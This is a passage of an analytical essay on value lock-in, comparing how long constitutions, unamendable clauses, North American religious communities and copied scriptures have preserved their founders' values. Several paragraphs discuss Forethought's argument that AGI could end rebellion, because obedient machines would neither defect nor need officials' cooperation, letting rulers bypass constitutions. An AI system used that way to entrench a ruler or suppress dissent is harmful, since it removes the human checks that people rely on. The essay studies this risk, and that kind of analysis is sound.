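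A long-lived constitution may preserve very little of what its drafters wanted. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 characteristics. A new constitution had a correlation of 0.53 with the one it replaced, while a constitution amended during a given year had a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier version. If these changes compounded, about 31 years with amendments would alter a constitution as much as replacing it. They might compound more slowly in practice, because amendments often revisit the same few articles.

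Even the flexible constitutions are far less durable than lock-in requires. Their 70% chance of lasting 50 years implies an average risk of ending of about one in 140 per year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need a risk of about one in 1.4 million per year, roughly 10,000 times lower.

### Unamendable clauses

Some drafters have tried to put their most important principles beyond amendment. In 1665 the king of Denmark and Norway issued a law that established his absolute power and declared it valid for all time. It lasted until 1814 in Norway and until the end of the 1840s in Denmark. Delaware's constitution of 1776 made its declaration of rights, its two-chamber legislature and even the state's name unalterable. A convention replaced the whole document in 1792 and changed the name from "The Delaware State" to "the State of Delaware". According to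 Elkins and colleagues, a Bolivian constitution of 1828 banned all amendments until 1838. Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831.

The best-known clause of this kind today is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It forbids any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Garlicki and Roznai (2019) point out in *Introduction* that its drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote reached the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change after the police had arrested or driven into hiding many of the deputies who would have voted against. The Nazis ended the republic without ever formally repealing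 its constitution.

The protected principles have lasted 77 years, but it is hard to know how much the clause contributed. Germany has been rich and at peace for most of that time, and no majority large enough to amend the Basic Law has tried to abolish democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). The clause may have deterred some proposals, but court cases would not show this.

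The Basic Law has changed considerably outside its protected core. *The Basic Law* (2013), an English translation with commentary, counts 59 amendments up to July 2012. European law has also displaced or supplemented much of what the text provides. *The German Basic Law and the evolution of European integration* quotes the legal scholar Jens Woelk on the problem of "silent constitutional revision", in which the constitution changes without anyone rewriting the relevant words. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind its drafters.

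Evidence from other countries is discouraging. Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examines 114 decisions by the highest courts of European countries between 1945 and 2016. The courts struck down amendments in 28 cases, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. In Hein's judgement, only about a third of these rulings protected essentials such as democracy or human rights, and most of the others restricted democratic self-government without good reason. He concludes that unamendable clauses aren't an effective defence of democracy. Other scholars might classify some of the rulings differently, but an unamendable clause still transfers power from legislators to the judges who interpret it, and the judges' values can change.

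### Four sources of instability

Forethought names four reasons why governments have failed to remain stable in the past, and argues that each might matter much less in a future with AGI. They are foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. It doesn't claim that the list is complete or that the categories are separate. The four historical cases fit them as follows:

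| Order | Foreign intervention | Ageing and death | Changes favouring new values | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin dynasty | No | Founder's death led to a disputed succession | Little sign | Decisive |
| Confucian examinations | Defeats in 1895 and 1900 | No | Modern science and industry | Not decisive |
| Tokugawa shogunate | American fleet in 1853 | No | Modern weapons and trade | Decisive |
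| Soviet Union | Rivalry with richer countries | Three leaders died before Gorbachev | Some | Troops and republics stopped obeying |

AGI alone wouldn't end foreign intervention. Forethought's argument relies on a world government to do that, and Forethought claims only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. The examinations and the Tokugawa shogunate might well have lasted longer without foreign pressure. But the absence of strong outsiders doesn't guarantee stability, since Qin collapsed after it had conquered all its rival kingdoms.

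The importance of rulers' deaths is less clear. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be true if most dictators lose power before they die, but the few secure regimes change mainly when a new leader takes over. The Tokugawa shogunate kept its basic arrangement through 15 shoguns, so a ruler's death seems to matter most where the successor can redefine what the regime stands for. An AGI that didn't age would avoid the changes that successions bring, provided that it could keep its values as it learned.

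Forethought's examples of technological and social change are farming, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. It expects such effects to stop once people have invented every major technology. They could stop earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention would let a weak faction overtake it. The fall of the shogunate is consistent with this, because Satsuma and Chōshū were already powerful when they began buying modern weapons. The examinations are a harder case, since no faction overthrew them. The court gave them up because it cared more about the survival of the state. A power without rivals would not face that choice, but it might still decide that some other goal mattered more than its founders' doctrine.

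AGI would probably make the most difference to rebellion. Forethought distinguishes revolts that succeed because a regime's supporters join or tolerate them from revolts that succeed despite their resistance. Many are of the first kind. One of Qin's leading generals surrendered to the rebels with his army in 207 BCE, and the Soviet coup failed partly because soldiers and officers would not attack the crowd. Reliable machines would not defect in this way, and they could also be numerous enough to defeat the second kind of revolt.

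The list has no separate category for rulers who change the political order from above, as Gorbachev and the Chinese court of 1905 did. Elkins and colleagues regard an ambitious executive as the main threat to a constitution. They think judges alone can't stop a determined president, so citizens and other politicians have to act together. A written text helps them do this by defining what counts as a violation, so each person can expect others to object too.

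Whether AGI would strengthen this protection depends on whom the machines obey. A president could not get around a constitution that they enforced as written. But if they obeyed whoever held office, the president would no longer need soldiers, police officers or officials to cooperate. Refusing to cooperate is the main way people without weapons have enforced constitutions. Vargas needed the army's support to discard the constitution of 1934, and the army forced him from office in 1945.

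## Religious communities that tried to stay the same

Small religious communities are easier to measure than dynasties and constitutions, because many of them record births, marriages and departures. Three communities in North America tried to live by fixed rules while the society around them changed. The Shakers have almost disappeared, but the Hutterites and the Amish have grown for more than a century. In the table, retention means the share of children who stay as adults.

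| | Shakers | Hutterites | Amish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 to 6,000 in the mid-1800s, 2 in 2026 | 443 in the 1870s, 31,521 in 1990, 58,392 in 2024 | 318,390 in 2017, 421,200 in 2026 |
| Children per woman | None | Nine or ten around 1950, 4.8 by 1990 | Just over six |
| Retention | Few foster children stayed | 98% into the 1970s, lower now | 85% or more |
| Main limits on variation | Celibacy, shared property, confession | Shared property, small colonies, own schools | Local church rules, shunning, limits on technology |

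### The Shakers

Ann Lee, the leader of the Shakers, brought eight followers from England to America in 1774. Shakers shared their property and were celibate, and couples who joined gave up their marriages.

A celibate group has to recruit a replacement for every member who dies or leaves. If Shakers stayed for 30 years on average, they needed about 133 recruits a year to keep 4,000 members. For a time they found these recruits at religious revivals. They also took in orphans, but few of them stayed as adults. After the Civil War, factories undersold the Shakers' workshops, and many members left to earn a living elsewhere. The last community, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, still accepts newcomers and receives about two enquiries a week.

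The Shakers kept their central rule, celibacy, for 250 years but lost nearly all their members. Tomasik cites the contrast between Shakers and Catholics, who may have children but may not use birth control, as a rare modern example of strong evolutionary pressure on values. Yet Catholic monks and nuns are also celibate, and some of their orders have lasted over a thousand years because they recruit from a church whose other members have children.

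### The Hutterites

The Hutterites began sharing their possessions in Moravia in 1528 but gave up this defining practice in the 1690s. In the 1750s, Protestants whom the Habsburgs had deported from Carinthia met the few remaining Hutterites, read an account of the faith that Peter Riedemann had written in the 1540s, and joined them. The enlarged group restored shared property in 1762, lost it again around 1820, and revived it in 1859. Riedemann's book worked somewhat like a backup, though it depended on readers who wanted to restore what it described.

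When the Hutterites moved to the Dakota Territory in the 1870s, only 443 of the 1,265 migrants chose to live communally. The others took private farms and, according to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan, eventually merged with the Mennonites around them. The communal group has since grown 132-fold. The two groups had the same faith and ancestry, so communal life probably accounts for much of the difference in their outcomes, although the most committed families may have been the ones who chose it.

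Hutterite colonies limit variation by running their own schools, and their preachers traditionally read out seventeenth-century sermons instead of writing new ones. *Hutterite Families* reports that parents still largely follow child-rearing rules that Riedemann set down in 1545, though since about 1980 they have started toilet training at about two years instead of three months. The Hutterites are much less conservative about work. *Hutterites* (Solis, 2024) describes large farms that use modern techniques.

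The Hutterites' fertility has changed more than their sermons. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer's 1953 study made them famous among demographers, and Bostrom cited it in 2004 for his figure of nine children per woman. Other estimates for that period are slightly higher, such as the median of 10.4 live births given in *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990).

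These figures were long out of date by the time Bostrom wrote. *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing 1980) compared the Hutterites of Alberta in 1971 with the population that Eaton and Mayer had described. Annual births had fallen from 45.9 to 38.4 per thousand people, the average age at which women married had risen from 22.0 to 24.9, and the share of women over 30 who had never married had risen from 5.4% to 14.8%. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, fertility had fallen to 4.8 births per woman by 1990.

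Later marriage was only part of the cause. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* found that fertility within marriage rose until the generation of women born in 1926–1930 and then fell, particularly at ages 30 to 39. Couples deciding to stop after several children would produce this pattern. Inbreeding may have contributed, since *Inbreeding effects on fertility in humans* found that the most inbred Hutterite women took longer to conceive. Steven Nolt, who directed the recent census, suggests that standard colony housing leaves little room for large families.

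At their 1950 rate of natural increase, the Hutterites would have doubled in number every 17 years. Between 1990 and 2024 they grew more slowly, at a rate that would double their number every 38 years. Bostrom's general point still holds, because their beliefs still lead them to have more children than their neighbours. But their religious objection to birth control didn't keep family size constant, and forecasts that extend a sect's growth for centuries assume that such beliefs will.

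The Hutterites have also divided. They have three main branches, and the largest, the Schmiedeleut, split in 1992. Janzen (2005) links the split to the Hutterites' relationship with the Bruderhof, another communal movement, and reports that the divided Schmiedeleut were retaining fewer of their children than the other branches. The most traditional branch, the Lehrerleut, has grown fastest. Its number of colonies grew by 16.5% between 2009 and 2024, compared with about 9% for the Schmiedeleut. This raised the Lehrerleut's share of all colonies by only about one percentage point, but the share would keep rising if the difference in growth continued.

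When a colony approaches 150 people, about half of them leave to found a new one. The Lehrerleut draw lots to decide who goes. The other branches decide by discussion, which makes it easier for like-minded members to sort themselves into separate colonies.

### The Amish

The Amish began in 1693, when Jakob Ammann and his followers broke with other Swiss Anabaptists, largely over how strictly to shun people who had left or broken the rules. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are now 421,200 Amish in North America and that their number doubles about every 20 years. The centre's figures suggest somewhat slower growth lately, with a doubling time of about 22 years at the average rate since 2017 and 28 years at the past year's rate, though annual estimates are rough.

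*Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) found just over six children per woman in two independent sources, a national survey and the directories that Amish communities print for themselves. It found little or no overall decline in fertility. Couples in the less strict churches showed modest signs of limiting their families, while the strictest group in the survey showed none. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) reports that fertility in one Ohio settlement did fall, closely following the national trend, so isolation may protect some settlements better than others.

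Amish churches judge a technology by how they expect it to affect family and community life. Each congregation sets its own rules, and many forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane. The rules have changed a lot. Among the Pennsylvania Dutch speakers in Stone's survey, most of whom are probably Amish, only 44% had no household phone and only 37% lived on a farm.

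Disputes over such rules often end in separation. In the 1860s and 1870s, a majority of Amish congregations chose a more open course and gradually merged with the Mennonites. The Old Order Amish descend from the minority who refused. Another group left the Old Order in 1927 and soon accepted cars, and the New Order Amish separated in the 1960s over technology and stricter standards for young people. The Young Center lists church conflict among the reasons families start new settlements. However, Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2025) notes that rival affiliations often share a settlement and its resources.

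These divisions affect the statistics. The Young Center counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so it stops counting a congregation that buys cars. This is partly why the Amish appear to have kept the buggy.

### Departure as selection

Neither the Hutterites nor the Amish stopped evolution. Their members vary, they have more children than their neighbours, and most of those children keep the faith. In Price equation terms, their values correlate with having many successors. Some of those values, such as pacifism and plain dress, may not raise fertility themselves but can spread because they belong to the same way of life as large families.

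Large families also let a community lose many of its children without shrinking. If each couple has six children who survive to adulthood, the population stays constant as long as one in three stays and marries within the community. A community with the general American rate of 1.66 children per woman would shrink even if nobody left. But high fertility isn't enough if too many children leave. Religious families in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has still grown.

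Departures also change the mix of views in a community. Suppose that 20 of every 100 young people want to relax the rules, and that half of these leave along with 5 of the other 80. The community loses 15% of its young people, and the share who want looser rules falls from 20% to about 12%. If children inherited their parents' views on the rules exactly, five generations of departures would reduce that share to about 1%. If they didn't inherit these views at all, each new generation would start at 20% again, and departures would only stop dissent from building up.

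Nobody knows where the Amish fall between these extremes. According to a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, 10–15% have left in recent years, compared with 18–24% in the past. If the inclination to leave were partly inherited, the share would fall as leavers took that inclination with them. But Amish schools and businesses have also multiplied, which makes it easier to stay. Charles Hurst and David McConnell found in *An Amish Paradox* (2010) that strict churches in one large Ohio settlement kept more of their children than the New Order did, so selection probably also acts between churches.

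At least one important trait, family size, seems to pass only weakly from parents to children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites correlations of only 0.09 and 0.07 between the family sizes of nineteenth-century Amish couples and those of the wives' and husbands' parents. Neighbours may matter more. Shetler and Anderson found in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* that neighbours' attitudes helped predict how many children Amish women had.

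These communities are strong evidence against the claim that preserving values always requires stopping evolution. Selection helped preserve their values, as it preserved the game instructions in Hintze's experiments. But their method works only if dissenters can leave. A person who leaves the Amish can find a job in the next town. Dissenters in a singleton would have nowhere else to go, so it would have to tolerate or suppress them.

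### Short histories and lost communities

The Hutterites have existed for almost 500 years, or about 20 generations, and in that time they gave up shared property twice. Even if their values had never lapsed, this would show with 95% confidence only that the risk of a lapse was below about 14% per generation.

They have also depended on their host societies. Before 1622 there were 20,000 to 30,000 Hutterites in Moravia and Hungary. War, plague, expulsion and forced conversion reduced them to 67 by 1767. In the First World War, two Hutterite conscientious objectors died after mistreatment in an American military prison, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. The University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* explains that the Canadian government let Hutterites refuse military service in the Second World War. Alberta, however, restricted their land purchases from 1942 to 1973. The Amish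 have fared better. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the draft, from the requirement to attend school until sixteen and from social security. A society responsible for its own defence could not rely on such exemptions.

The survivors were also unusual. The Amish who stayed in Europe merged with other churches, and their last congregation closed in 1937. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found that religious ones tended to outlast secular ones. But nearly all the communes have failed, including many whose members were as committed as the Hutterites.

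### Copying scripture

Hutterites and Amish both read a Bible whose oldest parts scribes have copied for well over two thousand years. Jewish law requires a scribe to copy a scroll of the Torah, the Bible's first five books, from a written model and to say each word aloud. One missing or extra letter makes the scroll unfit for worship until someone corrects it, and the Talmud forbids keeping an uncorrected book for more than 30 days. Between about 600 and 1000 CE, scholars known as Masoretes added vowel signs and marginal notes that recorded how often unusual spellings occurred. These practices helped people find and correct copying errors, much as checksums and repairs do for digital records.

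They did not work perfectly. The Talmud says that earlier scholars had counted every letter of the Torah, and it names the middle one. In today's scrolls, which have 304,805 letters, that letter is nearly 5,000 places past the middle. In the same passage, the rabbis admit that they no longer know exactly which words take certain optional letters.

The Dead Sea Scrolls, found from 1947 onwards, let scholars compare the medieval text with copies about a thousand years older. A scroll of Isaiah from about 125 BCE differs from the medieval text in more than 2,600 places, or one for every six or seven words, mostly in spelling. Other fragments belong to an edition of Jeremiah that was about an eighth shorter. Yet scrolls from the first and second centuries CE found elsewhere in the Judean desert match the medieval text closely. In 2016 Brent Seales and colleagues used computer scans to read a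 charred scroll of Leviticus at least 1,600 years old. Its legible consonants matched the medieval text exactly.

So the text became highly stable only after one version had displaced the others. The textual scholar Emanuel Tov attributes that version's success mainly to the Roman wars, which the groups that used other versions did not survive as organised communities. Accurate copying then preserved the result of this selection between communities.

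Torah scrolls from Yemen now differ from those of most other Jewish communities in nine letters, or one in about 34,000. This small difference understates how often scribes made mistakes, because they checked their copies against respected models. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Kennicott had about 600 medieval Hebrew manuscripts compared and found thousands of small differences. If each scribe got one letter in 10,000 wrong and nobody checked the copies, each new scroll would add about 30 errors, and a chain of 50 copies would accumulate about 1,500.

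The text of the Quran became fixed much faster. According to Muslim tradition, the caliph Uthman had a standard text prepared around 650, sent copies to the main cities and ordered other versions burned. Marijn van Putten, a linguist, showed in 2019 that 14 early manuscripts share the same arbitrary pattern of switching between two spellings of one phrase, which suggests that they all descend from a single written original. Medieval scholars listed about 40 small differences among the copies in the main cities, or roughly one for every 2,000 words. An erased text beneath the writing on a parchment found in Sanaa in 1972 differs more from the standard, so at least one other version existed.

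Even this text left room for variation. The early copies omitted most vowels and many of the dots that distinguish one consonant from another, and reciters supplied them from memory. In the tenth century the scholar Ibn Mujahid approved seven systems of reading. The opening chapter calls God the "master" of the Day of Judgement in one system and the "king" in another.

### New interpretations of the same words

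Jewish law changed even though scribes copied the Torah accurately. The penalty in Exodus is an eye for an eye, but the rabbis of the Talmud ruled that the offender must pay compensation instead. Deuteronomy requires the stoning of a stubborn and rebellious son, but the rabbis set so many conditions that, according to one opinion in the Talmud, no such execution ever took place or ever would. The Torah allows a man several wives, but around the year 1000 a ban associated with Rabbi Gershom of Mainz ended this for most European Jews.

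The Quran regulates slavery and encourages owners to free slaves. For over a thousand years, Muslim jurists treated slavery as lawful. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981, and most Muslim scholars today consider it forbidden. In 2014 the Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women and cited scripture and classical law to justify it. More than 120 Muslim scholars replied in an open letter that Islam forbids bringing slavery back.

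Both sides in that dispute accepted the same Quran. Old texts can even lead some readers to revive practices that most others have abandoned, as the Islamic State did with slavery and the Hutterites did with shared property.
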